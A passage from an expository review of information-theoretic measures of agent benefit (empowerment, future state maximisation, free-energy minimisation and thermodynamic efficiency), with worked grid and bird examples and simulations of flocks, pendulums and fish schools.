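Here $A_t^n$ is the sequence of actions from time $t$ to time $t+n-1$. The maximum is over all probability distributions on these sequences, unrestricted by any policy. An agent with a hundred possible actions has zero empowerment if the results all look the same to it.

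If each sequence of actions has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. Noise lowers the value because it makes the outcomes of different actions overlap. The bird whose follower copies nine turns out of ten has an empowerment of 0.53 bits over what it sees the follower do, even if the bird never turns.

Suppose an agent on a square grid can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west. Its sensor reports which cell it is in, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

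| Position | Cells within reach in one step | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 |

In the corner, two of the five actions run into walls and have the same result as staying put, so the agent has only three different outcomes available. On an unbounded grid, the agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells within $n$ steps, which gives 13 cells, or 3.70 bits, for two steps.

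Empowerment is a score for situations. To turn it into behaviour, the agent predicts where each action would lead and picks the one with the highest expected score. In Chen and Prokopenko's notation, with $w$ for the state of the world, the rule is

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{w} p(w_{t+1}=w\mid w_t,a_t)\,\mathfrak{E}(w)$$

The agent in the corner will have 1.58 bits of empowerment if it stays and 2 bits if it steps along either wall, so it takes the step. Stepping away from the wall then puts it on open floor, with 2.32 bits. No other move would increase its one-step empowerment, but with a longer horizon it would move further towards the middle of the room.

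The agent never uses the influence it has gained. On open floor, the maximum in the definition occurs when the agent picks all five actions equally often, but an agent that follows the rule may stand still. Salge and colleagues therefore see empowerment as complementing measures that drive exploration. Empowerment gives an agent in a highly empowered position no reason to explore, even if it knows little about its surroundings, whereas the robots of Martius and colleagues kept abandoning whatever they were doing.

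### What the agent knows about its situation

The values in the table are state-dependent, which means that each is a capacity calculated for one known state of the world:

$$\mathfrak{E}(w) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S\mid w)$$

Averaging these over all states, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the agent's average state-dependent empowerment. Context-free empowerment applies to an agent that doesn't know the state. It averages the world's responses first and computes a single capacity afterwards, from

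$$p(s\mid a) = \sum_w p(w)\,p(s\mid a,w)$$

State-dependent and context-free empowerment can differ greatly. Suppose the grid has no walls and its edges wrap around, so that an agent leaving on the right re-enters on the left, and the agent is equally likely to start in any cell. Its state-dependent empowerment is 2.32 bits everywhere. Its context-free empowerment is zero, because when its starting cell is unknown, every action leaves it equally likely to be in any cell. According to Salge and colleagues, partial knowledge always gives a value between the context-free and state-dependent values, or equal to one of them.

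Klyubin and colleagues tested the state-dependent measure in two small worlds. In one, a maze of 10 by 10 cells, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. The agent found these central places by looking only ten steps ahead, even though that distance depends on the whole maze. Salge and colleagues point out that this cannot hold in general, since something important may lie just beyond the horizon.

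The other world was an open grid with a box that the agent could push. Five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits when the agent was far from the box, which corresponds to 61 reachable cells. It rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could also choose where the box ended up. The increase disappeared if the agent could not see the box, since empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive.

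In both worlds the measure picks out places that a person would also consider useful. But neither world contains anything that could feed or kill the agent, so we cannot learn from them whether an animal that sought out such places would leave more offspring. Klyubin and colleagues suggest a way to include a predator. Once the agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment drops to zero.

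### Other agents as obstacles and landmarks

Other agents can block an agent's way like walls, which should lower its empowerment. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, looked for conditions under which two agents still gain from being together.

In their first experiment, two agents moved on an 8-by-8 wrap-around grid. Each had a rigid body and could move one cell at a time, unless the move would make the bodies overlap. Each agent's sensor reported the agent's own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other agent's position, with some noise. The researchers varied the size of the bodies, which changed how often the agents got in each other's way, and measured context-free empowerment one step ahead.

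When the agents' bodies could collide, empowerment increased with how much the agents sensed of each other's position. It also grew with body size up to a point, then fell once the agents blocked each other most of the time. Neither collisions nor shared information brought any gain alone.

Although the other agent is an obstacle, it increases the agent's influence, probably because the researchers measured context-free empowerment, which is zero for a lone agent on a wrap-around grid. The other agent serves as a landmark. An agent that has just tried to move east is more likely to have the other one directly to its east than directly to its west, because it cannot have come from a cell that the other one occupied. If it can perceive both positions, its sensors therefore carry some information about its action, but all the values were below 0.02 bits.

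Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, later examined two agents on a line and found that the value of constraint depends on how much the agents know about the state of their environment. Agents that knew most of it had the highest empowerment where the other agent constrained them least.

The second experiment in the 2007 paper extended the trade-off between freedom and constraint to a crowd. The researchers put between one and nearly a hundred agents on a 10 by 10 grid and let them move at random. Each agent sensed only the density of other agents in four directions. Empowerment was lowest when the grid was almost empty or almost full and peaked in between.

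An agent can't move on a full grid, while on an empty one it can go anywhere but has nothing to sense, because its sensor registers only other agents. A position sensor would remove this second limit, so the trade-off depends partly on the choice of sensor. Context-free empowerment peaked at the same density for every sensor range. When empowerment took the agent's current reading into account, the peak shifted with the range. Capdepuy and colleagues speculate that each kind of sensor suits a particular density, much as a species suits its niche.

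The agents tried to raise their empowerment only in the third experiment. A thousand agents moved on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and each sensed only the number of agents in the 7 by 7 square around it. Before moving, an agent worked out what it would sense after each possible action, then chose the action leading to the reading with the highest empowerment, according to the statistics collected so far. The researchers updated these statistics after every million moves, so the structures produced by the agents' behaviour went on to change that behaviour.

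The agents formed dense clusters without being instructed to. Some clusters pulsed, and some were surrounded by a membrane-like ring of other agents. Regions of different density also formed. In one run, empowerment rose steeply between about the 65th and the 130th update as a regular structure took shape. But every structure eventually dissolved, and empowerment in that run stayed below 0.01 bits, so the agents gained very little from this order.

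### Order that lasts until someone uses it

Capdepuy found a much larger gain by searching directly for the best arrangement instead of requiring the agents to find it. With 50 agents on a 10 by 10 grid, each able to sense whether the four adjacent cells were occupied, the search arrived at a checkerboard. An agent that stays put on a checkerboard senses nobody. If it moves west, it senses agents to the north, south and west, and each of the other moves also produces a different pattern. The five actions lead to five different readings, so every agent has the maximum empowerment of 2.32 bits, even without knowing its state.

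This is a clear case of a group becoming ordered because order gives each member influence. Fifty agents placed at random on 100 cells have a configuration entropy of about 96 bits. If they always formed one of the two possible checkerboards, the entropy would be 1 bit.

However, the calculation moves one agent at a time and holds all the others in place. If many agents used their options at once, the pattern would disappear, and they would lose most of their empowerment. The difference between having influence and using it therefore matters more for a group than for a single agent, because one member can destroy another's potential influence by using its own.

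### Treating other agents as interference

Counting outcomes works on small grids, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. In a continuous world without noise, the capacity can even be infinite. With several agents, moreover, the influence of each depends on what the others might do at the same time. Shah and colleagues address these problems by treating the agents like radio stations on one frequency, where each station sends to its own receiver and the others' signals are interference. Their method has five steps:

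1. They calculate how the whole system would move over the horizon if no agent acted, and then how much a small push by each agent would change every agent's final state. This is linearisation: it replaces complicated dynamics with proportional responses. The matrix $F^{(n,m)}$ contains the effect of agent $m$'s actions on agent $n$'s later state.
2. They split what agent $n$ will sense into signal, interference and sensor noise:

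$$Y^{(n)} \approx C^{(n)}F^{(n,n)}U^{(n)} + \sum_{m\neq n} C^{(n)}F^{(n,m)}U^{(m)} + Z^{(n)}$$

Here $U$ stands for an agent's sequence of actions, $C$ selects the part of its state that it senses, and $Z$ is the noise. Each agent divides a limited power budget among different patterns of action, giving more to those with a strong effect and little interference. This is called water-filling, because water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor is deepest where the floor is lowest. One agent's allocation changes the interference for the others, so the algorithm recalculates each agent's allocation in turn until the allocations stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could raise its empowerment by changing only its own allocation. An egoistic agent then moves to increase its own empowerment, while an altruistic agent moves to increase the empowerment of another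 agent that Shah and colleagues specify in advance.

If there is only one pattern of action, the resulting empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right)$$

where $P$ is the power of the agent's own signal at its sensor and $N$ the combined power of noise and interference. With $P = 3$ and $N = 1$ this gives 1 bit. If a neighbour's possible actions raise $N$ to 3, it falls to 0.5 bits. The neighbour does not have to do anything for this to happen, because the equilibrium concerns potential actions.

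The linear approximation is reliable only if the agents' actions are weak compared with the forces already at work. The last step is also inconsistent, because each agent chooses its move assuming that the others will do nothing, although all of them are choosing at the same time.

The computation should still be manageable for large groups whose members interact locally. In a simulated flock, the average influence between two members fell by a factor of about 700 between the nearest range of distances and the next, so the algorithm could ignore most pairs.

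### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

Shah and colleagues first applied the method to two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent controlled a motor at its own hinge, sensed its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. An upright pendulum has high empowerment because its balance is unstable, so a small push greatly changes where it will be a second later.

The outcome for egoistic agents depended on the strength of their motors. If one agent was much stronger, it swung itself up and stayed there, and the tendon held the weaker one down. If the agents were about equally strong, both could swing up together, but each generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated a much weaker partner. If both motors were too weak, neither agent got up.

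The egoistic agents follow the same rule in both cases, so "dominance" and "cooperation" describe only the outcome. Salge and colleagues had already noted that selfish maximisation can resemble different kinds of games, some in which one agent's gain is another's loss and others in which every agent ends up with high empowerment. The pendulums show that a single system can move from one kind to the other when only the agents' relative strength changes. This makes it hard to say in general whether a group gains when its members maximise empowerment.

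In another set of runs, the right-hand agent was altruistic and maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left-hand pendulum then reached the upright position over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not do so under purely egoistic control. It needed less strength when the right-hand pendulum was stronger.

### A flock that splits into opposing streams

The second system was a flock of 125 agents based on the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking from 1995. Each agent moves at constant speed across a plane whose edges wrap around, and it tends to turn towards its neighbours' headings. Shah and colleagues also let each agent control its own turning. Each agent sensed only its own heading.

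Without that control, the flock aligned almost completely and average empowerment fell steadily. With egoistic control, the agents kept much more of their empowerment and did not align. They started with random headings, formed thin filaments, and then settled into two streams moving in opposite directions.

This flock has some order even though its polarisation is close to zero. Suppose an observer records each agent's heading as one of eight compass directions. A random flock then has an entropy of 3 bits per agent, two equal and opposite streams have 1 bit, and a single aligned stream has 0. Measured by predictability gain, these agents have therefore become much more ordered, though less so than an aligned flock.

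Alignment reduces an agent's empowerment because its neighbours keep pulling it back to the common heading, so its turns have little lasting effect. It is less obvious why the agents should form opposing streams, but a plausible explanation is that an agent flying against its neighbours is like a pendulum balanced upright. The pull towards alignment acts on it from both sides, so a small turn either way grows.

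A variant with 100 agents fits this explanation. One agent, the "leader", was egoistic, and all the others maximised the leader's empowerment. The others aligned with one another while the leader flew the opposite way. The leader's empowerment rose, so the order among the others benefited an agent that wasn't part of it.

### Future state maximisation and the aligned flock

Earlier simulations based on nearly the same principle had produced the opposite result. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated agents that keep as many different future views as possible available to them, a rule they call future state maximisation.

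The agents are discs on an unbounded plane. At each step an agent can fly straight at 8, 10 or 12 disc radii per step, or turn 15 degrees left or right at a speed of 10. It sees through 40 sensors arranged in a circle, and a sensor reads 1 if other discs fill more than half of its field of view and 0 otherwise. For each of the five moves, the agent works through all the positions it could reach within four steps, assuming that all the others fly straight at a speed of 10. It then takes the move that leads to the largest number of distinct views, leaving out positions that follow a collision.

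Fifty such agents formed a cohesive flock with a polarisation of about 0.98, close to the 0.96 that Cavagna and colleagues measured in starlings. Collisions were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control case. In flocks of 50 to 200 agents, the correlation length grew with the size of the flock, as it does in starlings. The rule does not include alignment or cohesion, so this is the best evidence so far that keeping one's options open can produce a flock. Charlesworth and Turner did not set out to model starlings or any other particular animal.

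According to Charlesworth and Turner, agents in search of variety all fly the same way because the rule counts the views an agent could reach, not how varied the flock is at present. An agent can reach the most views within an ordered group. In the model, a single disc more than about 25 radii away is too small to trigger a sensor. Two agents that fly in opposite directions at normal speed move 20 radii further apart at every step, so they lose sight of each other within two steps and never meet again. An agent with no others in sight has the same blank view wherever it goes.

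The rule explains how a flock stays together better than how it forms. A flock is stable once it exists, but agents that start far apart or with disordered headings split into separate groups because they cannot find the ordered state within a four-step horizon, although a longer one helps.

The other weakness is that each agent assumes the others will fly straight, which might itself produce the alignment. Charlesworth and Turner tested other assumptions, for example that the others follow a version of the Vicsek model with a certain amount of noise. They measured the resulting order, used it as the expected order in the next run, and repeated the procedure. Expected and actual order converged on the same value whether the initial expectation was too high or too low. Alignment therefore doesn't depend on assuming straight flight. But under another of the assumptions, the flock broke up when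 agents expected a polarisation below about 0.9, so they may still have to expect a lot of order from one another.

The two simulated flocks differ in several ways:

| | Charlesworth and Turner | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent senses | Which directions other agents block | Its own heading |
| Space | Unbounded plane | Plane with edges that wrap around |
| Built-in alignment | None | Neighbours pull each other into line |
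| Expected behaviour of others | They fly straight on | Their possible actions are interference |
| Control | Five moves, including changes of speed | Continuous control of turning |
| Polarisation | About 0.98 | Close to 0 |

The quantities that the agents maximise differ much less than their behaviour does. When outcomes are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of readings the agent can reach. Future state maximisation counts nearly the same thing, but includes readings along the way as well as at the end. The difference in behaviour therefore probably comes from the rest of the set-up.

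Shah and colleagues emphasise the sensors. Neighbours affect an agent that senses only its own heading solely through their pull, so it does best where that pull restricts it least, but an agent that senses only other agents needs them nearby. The shape of the space may also matter, since opposing streams would separate permanently on an unbounded plane but keep meeting on a wrap-around one. The two experiments differ in too many respects to show which factor is decisive.

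Even within one model, the principle can produce different degrees of order. In *Environmental Path-Entropy and Collective Motion*, Devereux and Turner (2023) replaced the count of views with the entropy of an agent's possible future paths through the states of its environment. Their agents formed aligned flocks like those of birds, disordered swarms like those of insects, or rotating clusters like those of fish.

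## Free-energy minimisation: the case for building in preferred outcomes

A starling dies if its body temperature moves more than a few degrees from normal. Predictive information doesn't reflect this. If the bird's temperature swung regularly between fever and chill, its temperature sensor readings would be varied and predictable, so the bird would score well until it died. Empowerment does better because a dead bird has no influence, but the measure reflects the danger only if death falls within its time horizon.

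The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues argue that an organism must stay within certain states, so a measure of its benefit has to specify which ones. A living starling occupies very few of the conditions its matter could be in, so its condition would rarely surprise an observer who knew what starlings are like. Surprise here means improbability, measured as $-\log_2 p(s)$ for a sensor state $s$ under a model. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the theory through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, summarises it as "avoid surprises and you will last longer". Variety in what an agent senses raises both its predictive information and its average surprise, so on this view variety is a disadvantage.

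### Variational free energy

An agent can't usually calculate its surprise, because it would have to add up the probability of its sensor reading over every possible state of the world. Friston's theory therefore uses an upper bound that the agent can calculate. The agent has a generative model $p(s,w)$, which gives the joint probability of sensor state $s$ and world state $w$, and a belief $q(w)$ about the present state of the world. The variational free energy is

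$$F = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log_2\frac{q(w)}{p(s,w)}\right] = D\big(q(w)\parallel p(w\mid s)\big) - \log_2 p(s)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over the agent's belief. The divergence is never negative, so $F$ is at least as large as the surprise. The two are equal when the agent's belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives. Chen and Prokopenko also write the same quantity as complexity minus accuracy:

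$$F = \underbrace{D\big(q(w)\parallel p(w)\big)}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log_2 p(s\mid w)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity is how far the agent has moved from its prior belief, and accuracy is how well its new belief explains what it senses.

Suppose a bird thinks there is a 10% chance that a falcon is near. Its neighbours give an alarm call nine times in ten when there is a falcon and one time in ten when there isn't, and the bird hears a call. If it ignores the call and stays at 10%, the complexity is zero but the accuracy is poor, and the free energy is 3.00 bits. If it jumps to 90%, the accuracy improves but the complexity rises by the same amount, so the free energy is still 3.00 bits. The free energy is lowest, at 2.47 bits, when the bird's belief is 50%, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives.

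That minimum is also the surprise of hearing a call at all, so the bird can lower it only by changing what it hears, not by changing its beliefs. Silence has a surprise of 0.29 bits, and the bird could obtain it equally well by flying somewhere safe or by blocking its ears.

Chen and Prokopenko note that free energy gets its name from its formula, which resembles an energy minus an entropy. It isn't energy in the physical sense. Other researchers have linked lower complexity to lower energy use, but the theory includes no comparison of information gained with energy used.

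### Where the preference enters

Variational free energy applies to a sensor reading that the agent already has. To choose between actions, the agent needs a score for readings it might get, and active inference uses expected free energy. For an action $a$ it is

$$G(a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p^*(s)\big]}_{\text{misfit with preferences}} - \underbrace{I(W;S\mid a)}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

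and the agent favours actions with a low $G$. The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the world from the outcome. The distribution $p^*$ is the prior preference, which assigns high probability to the outcomes that the agent is to seek. The external target enters the formula here and nowhere else.

If the preference is flat over $n$ possible outcomes, the first term is $\log_2 n$ whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice and only information gain remains. Kiefer (2025) also notes, in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, that without the preference, minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising information gain.

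Researchers often split the formula differently, into risk and ambiguity:

$$G(a) = \underbrace{D\big(q(s\mid a)\parallel p^*(s)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{H(S\mid W,a)}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

The total is the same in this version, but risk also includes the variety of the outcomes, so deleting the whole risk term isn't equivalent to making the preference flat. Deleting it leaves only ambiguity, which falls to zero if the sensors never change. Chen and Prokopenko's comparison of utilities on the Ising model uses only the ambiguity term, so it does not test the full measure.

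A hungry bird that can fly to a field or a hedge illustrates how the preference affects a choice. The bird knows the field well and finds food there nine times out of ten. The hedge is equally likely to be full of berries or bare, and going there would show which, for an information gain of 1 bit. Going to the field would teach the bird nothing about the hedge. The only two outcomes are fed and hungry.

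| Preferred probability of being fed | $G$ of hedge (bits) | $G$ of field (bits) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (flat) | 0.00 | 1.00 | Hedge |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.52 | Hedge |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.47 | Field |

The bird's senses, options and knowledge are the same in every row, but its choice switches when the preferred probability of being fed passes about 0.85. The formula also works for a bird that prefers to be fed only 10% of the time. That bird avoids the field, which scores 3.00 bits, because there is too much food there.

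Someone or something therefore has to supply a sensible preference. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that active-inference agents generally can't learn which preferences they should have, and that researchers have paid little attention to how to specify them. They trained ten agents with each of four kinds of preference to cross a 3-by-3 grid from one corner to the opposite one. When the preference specified a definite cell for every step, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents whose preference covered only the final goal failed more often, but they learned more about the grid and eventually discovered all six shortest routes. So how much an agent explores depends on the form of its preference, even when the goal is the same.

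### Schools of agents that expect company

*Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) is the main application to groups. It simulates schools of agents that each try to predict how far away their neighbours are. Each agent senses the average distance to its neighbours, and how fast that distance is changing, in four 60-degree sectors, which leaves a blind zone behind it. The agent's generative model includes the belief that the distance always tends back towards 1 unit.

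The agent reduces its variational free energy in two ways at once, by revising its estimate of the distances and by turning. With a single sector, its heading $\mathbf{v}$ changes according to

$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = \pi\,(y' - \mu')\,\Delta\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $y'$ is the observed rate of change of the distance, $\mu'$ the rate that the agent expects, $\pi$ the reliability it assigns to its observations, and $\Delta\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ the average direction towards its neighbours. If the neighbours are 3 units away, the agent expects them to come closer. When they don't, $y' - \mu'$ is positive and the agent turns towards them. If they are too close, the agent expects them to move away, and turns away itself when they don't. This produces the attraction and repulsion that earlier flocking models specify as forces.

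Groups of 50 such agents travelled together in one direction, circled a common centre or milled about without order, depending on the parameters. Heins and colleagues ran 500 trials for each combination of two parameters, which describe how reliable and how smooth an agent believes its sensations to be. As either increased, the groups changed from directed travel to circling. At still higher values they tended to align again and break up, so believing its senses to be very precise does not help an agent stay in a group.

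Two further experiments come closer to measuring a benefit. In one, some members of a group of 30 also sensed their distance to a target and expected it to shrink to zero. The group reached the target more often when it had more of these informed members, provided that the agents gave moderate weight to their neighbours. If they gave too much, they ignored the informed members, and if they gave too little, the group split up. In the other experiment, the researchers made some agents falsely sense something approaching and passing. Groups whose members could adjust their own models turned more strongly, and their response depended more on how many agents had received this false signal.

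Heins and colleagues say that these patterns emerge without behavioural rules or goals built into the agents, but the expected distance of 1 unit works as a goal. The agents keep expecting this distance when the actual distance differs, and they move to make the expectation true. In an appendix, the researchers derive the alignment rule of older flocking models by having each agent expect to fly in the same direction as its neighbours. It seems that choosing the matching expectation can produce a wide range of social forces. The approach adds an interpretation of the forces' strengths as beliefs about reliability, and a way for agents to adjust those strengths.

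The researchers also had to choose the sectors, the sensing range and the noise. They left out trials in which an agent strayed more than 2 units from all the others for at least three of the last ten seconds, so the figures on alignment and circling describe only schools that stayed together. They present the work as a proof of concept and did not fit it to animal data. *A Mechanistic Model for Collective Motion from Sensorimotor Regularities* (2026) calls active-inference models of collective motion a genuine advance, but objects that their parameters don't correspond to anything in the animal.

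The simulation also tests only part of the theory. Its agents minimise variational free energy from moment to moment and never calculate expected free energy, so they don't seek information, and the flocking comes entirely from their expectations. But Charlesworth and Turner's agents formed a cohesive flock without any preferred distance, so a built-in preference for company is sufficient for a flock but not necessary.

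A group can also be the agent. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) constructs a generative model for a whole school of fish, which yields a belief about which way the water gets darker. The paper hypothesises that the school's movements carry out this inference, although no fish has the model. If so, we would also have to ask whose preferences the model contains, since what suits the school may not suit every fish.

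### The dark room

The best-known objection to the theory is that an animal wanting to avoid surprises should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing changes in such a room and the entropy of what the animal senses is therefore zero. But animals play, explore and look for food.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the model. Suppose a bird's model assigns darkness a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among sixteen daytime views. The bird then gets 6.6 bits of surprise from each look at a dark room and about 4 from each daytime view, so it is less surprised outside, although the view there varies more. If a cave animal's model assigns darkness 90% and divides the rest equally among the same views, the animal gets 0.15 bits from the dark room and 7.3 from each daytime view. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, natural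 selection can build in some of these expectations, such as an aversion to dehydration.

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues) gives a different reply, based on expected free energy. An agent that wants to avoid surprises over the long term needs to know its world, so it will leave the room to gain information even if this surprises it more at first. This reply requires no particular preference, but it works only while there is something to learn. Once the bird in the earlier example knows whether the hedge has berries, another visit gains it no information. With a flat preference, it would then have no reason to choose the hedge over the field, or either of them over a dark room. The theory therefore ultimately needs the reply based on preferences.

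Predictive information and empowerment do not have this problem. Both are zero in a room where the agent senses only darkness whatever it does, so an agent maximising either would avoid the room. But neither measure gives an agent a reason to prefer a warm, well-stocked place to a dangerous one that is equally varied or equally easy to influence.

### What is left of universality

The reply excludes the dark room by making the theory's predictions depend on the model. Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 dialogue, sees a dilemma: the theory is true by definition if it allows any model, because some model makes any behaviour unsurprising, but it recommends the dark room if it allows none. Thornton illustrates this with surprise-minimising robots that film a football match. One expects images to consist of plain blobs, so it finds a pink blob unsurprising and does nothing. Another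 expects chequered textures and wanders until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.

Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to natural selection, where the fit survive and survival shows that they were fit. Friston argues that evolution removes models that do badly, so each environment has one best model. The philosopher Andy Clark finds this hard to reconcile with a wood full of different species that all survive. Clark seems right. Natural selection narrows the range of preferences, but an owl and a vole in the same wood still need different ones, and we have to study each animal to find out what it prefers.

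Seth and colleagues concede that the free-energy principle is a framework rather than a testable hypothesis, and say its value lies in the testable models it generates. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but it means that although the formula applies to any agent, researchers cannot use it to predict what a particular agent will do until they specify that agent's preferences. Empowerment also requires researchers to choose sensors, actions and a horizon, but not a goal.

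### Does an evolved preference come from outside?

Friston could answer that evolution, rather than a designer, has set the preference of a real animal, and that the preference is now as much a part of the starling as its wings. Kiefer takes a middle position, saying that a built-in preference is a kind of intrinsic motivation because the agent did not learn it, but that in computer models it works much like a reward chosen by the designer. Torresan and colleagues use the term "extrinsic value" for the part of the score that depends on the built-in preference.

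Where a preference is stored is a separate question from what determines it. Two birds with the same senses, wings and surroundings have the same empowerment, but their expected free energies can still differ, as the hedge and the field show, so the preference is an additional input. Counting it as part of the bird's "internal organisation", which an intrinsic utility may use, would make almost any goal intrinsic as soon as somebody wrote it into an agent, including the target that Heins and colleagues gave their informed agents. The distinction between intrinsic and other utilities would then be useless.

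The case is stronger when the preference follows from how the body works. A biologist who knows that a bird's enzymes fail above a certain temperature could work out that the bird must stay below it, without being told what the bird wants. Kiefer mentions a version of active inference that partly achieves this by using the agent's general model of what it will observe as its preference, instead of a separate list of goals, though that model must still predict the right things.

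Evolved preferences can also be out of date. A liking for sugar helped our ancestors and now harms many people, but satisfying it still reduces expected free energy. An agent can therefore score well by getting what it seeks, even if that doesn't benefit it. This is another reason to class the measure as hybrid, even when evolution has set the preference.

### One family of measures

Kiefer argues that these measures have more in common than their supporters suggest, because under each of them an agent maximises some entropy under a constraint. An agent guided by empowerment seeks a large variety of outcomes that it can control, while one guided by active inference keeps its options open within the limits set by its generative model, which includes its preferences.

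The two measures are similar but not identical, even with flat preferences. An agent that knows everything about the open grid from the discussion of empowerment has nothing to learn there, so its expected information gain is zero, but its one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. Kiefer's equivalence depends on extending the usual free-energy formula with a term that rewards uncertainty about which actions the agent will take.

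The hardest case for Kiefer is the maximum occupancy principle, which seems to have no constraint at all. It tells an agent to maximise

$$V = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big[\alpha H(A_t\mid w_t)+\beta H(W_{t+1}\mid w_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ reduces the weight of the distant future, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the variety of actions and of their results. Such agents appear to pursue goals, for instance by finding food, because a dead agent has no more choices and its entropy stays at zero.

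Kiefer objects that this is true only in toy models. Death dissolves the boundary between a body and its surroundings, and a decaying body has more entropy than a living one, so an agent that only maximised entropy should favour death. The agent in these models avoids death only because the researchers have divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment, and count the entropy of those actions only while the agent exists. The argument persuasively shows that a measure without an explicit preference can still contain an assumption about survival in its choice of variables. It is much less clear that this makes entropy the core of all motivation, as Kiefer suggests, because the constraints differ greatly between measures and account for most of the differences in behaviour.

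### Is there a boundary around the agent?

The wider free-energy principle separates an agent from its environment with a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states. Once you know the state of the boundary, learning about the inside should give you no further information about the outside. Friston argues that such blankets arise wherever parts of a system interact only over short distances. Given a blanket and some further conditions, one can describe the inside as making inferences about the outside.

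Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, summarises the main criticisms. Raja and colleagues argue that one can draw a Markov blanket around almost anything after the fact and redescribe its behaviour as inference, which makes the theory hard to refute. Aguilera and colleagues showed that blankets in a class of simple linear systems need unusually sparse connections. Bruineberg and colleagues accuse researchers in the field of confusing a statistical property of data with a physical boundary.

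Pearson tested the idea on a simulated chemical reaction that forms spots. The spots grow, divide, compete for a substance that feeds them, and die, which makes them good candidates for simple organisms. Pearson took the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge as the blanket and measured the mutual information between the concentrations inside and just outside. Knowing the blanket should reduce this to zero, but knowing the flow raised it from 0.11 to 0.19 bits. It rose because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so anyone who knows the flow and one side can estimate the other. When Pearson used the concentrations at the edge as the blanket instead, the mutual information fell, but only by about a fifth.

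*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) had already argued that many of the earlier critics' objections apply only to fixed blankets. Flames and organisms have boundaries that move and exchange matter, and the paper proposes blankets that do the same. Such blankets answer some of the supposed counterexamples, but not Pearson's result, because Pearson redrew the edge of every spot in every frame. But Pearson tested particular boundary variables in one chemical system, and other variables might screen better. A band of surrounding fluid about as thick as a spot's radius did screen the spot from what lay beyond, though Pearson points out that this would happen in any field with short-range interactions.

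These criticisms do little to weaken the case for using expected free energy to score possible actions, because researchers who simulate agents specify the sensors themselves. They are objections to the much broader claim that anything that persists, including a flock, must be minimising free energy.

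## Thermodynamic efficiency: the case for counting the work that order costs

Predictive information, empowerment and free energy all leave out the work an agent does to obtain its benefit. An agent that maximises empowerment will cross a room for a gain of 0.1 bits, however much energy the walk takes. Chen and Prokopenko criticise this omission in their primer and propose thermodynamic efficiency as an alternative, which divides the group's predictability gain by the work needed to produce it.

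Thermodynamic efficiency here compares order with work, and it can take any value. It differs from the efficiency of a heat engine, which is the fraction of the energy input that comes out as useful work and so can't exceed 1.

### Order gained per unit of work

Suppose something slightly increases the coupling strength $J$ of a group, so that its members align more closely. The thermodynamic efficiency at that value of $J$ is

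$$\eta(J) = \frac{-\,dS/dJ}{d\langle W\rangle/dJ}$$

where $S$ is the configuration entropy and $\langle W\rangle$ the average work. This section uses natural logarithms, so entropy comes in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), and work comes in multiples of $kT$. The change must be slow enough for the group to stay in equilibrium throughout. A faster change would take more work.

In the Ising model, the energy is $-JX$, where $X=\sum\sigma_i\sigma_j$ is the alignment sum, the number of aligned neighbouring pairs minus the number of misaligned ones. The efficiency then follows in four steps:

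1. In equilibrium a configuration has the probability $e^{JX}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{JX}$ over all configurations.
2. Differentiating $\ln Z$ gives $d\ln Z/dJ = \langle X\rangle$. Since $-\ln Z$ is the free energy of physics in units of $kT$, and the work in a slow change equals the change in free energy, the work per unit of $J$ has the size $\langle X\rangle$.
3. Differentiating again gives $d\langle X\rangle/dJ = \mathrm{Var}(X)$, so the alignment sum responds most strongly to $J$ where it fluctuates most.
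4. The entropy is $S=\ln Z - J\langle X\rangle$. Its derivative is $\langle X\rangle-\langle X\rangle-J\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$, and the first two terms cancel.

The result is the fluctuation form of the efficiency:

$$\eta(J) = \frac{J\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\langle X\rangle}$$

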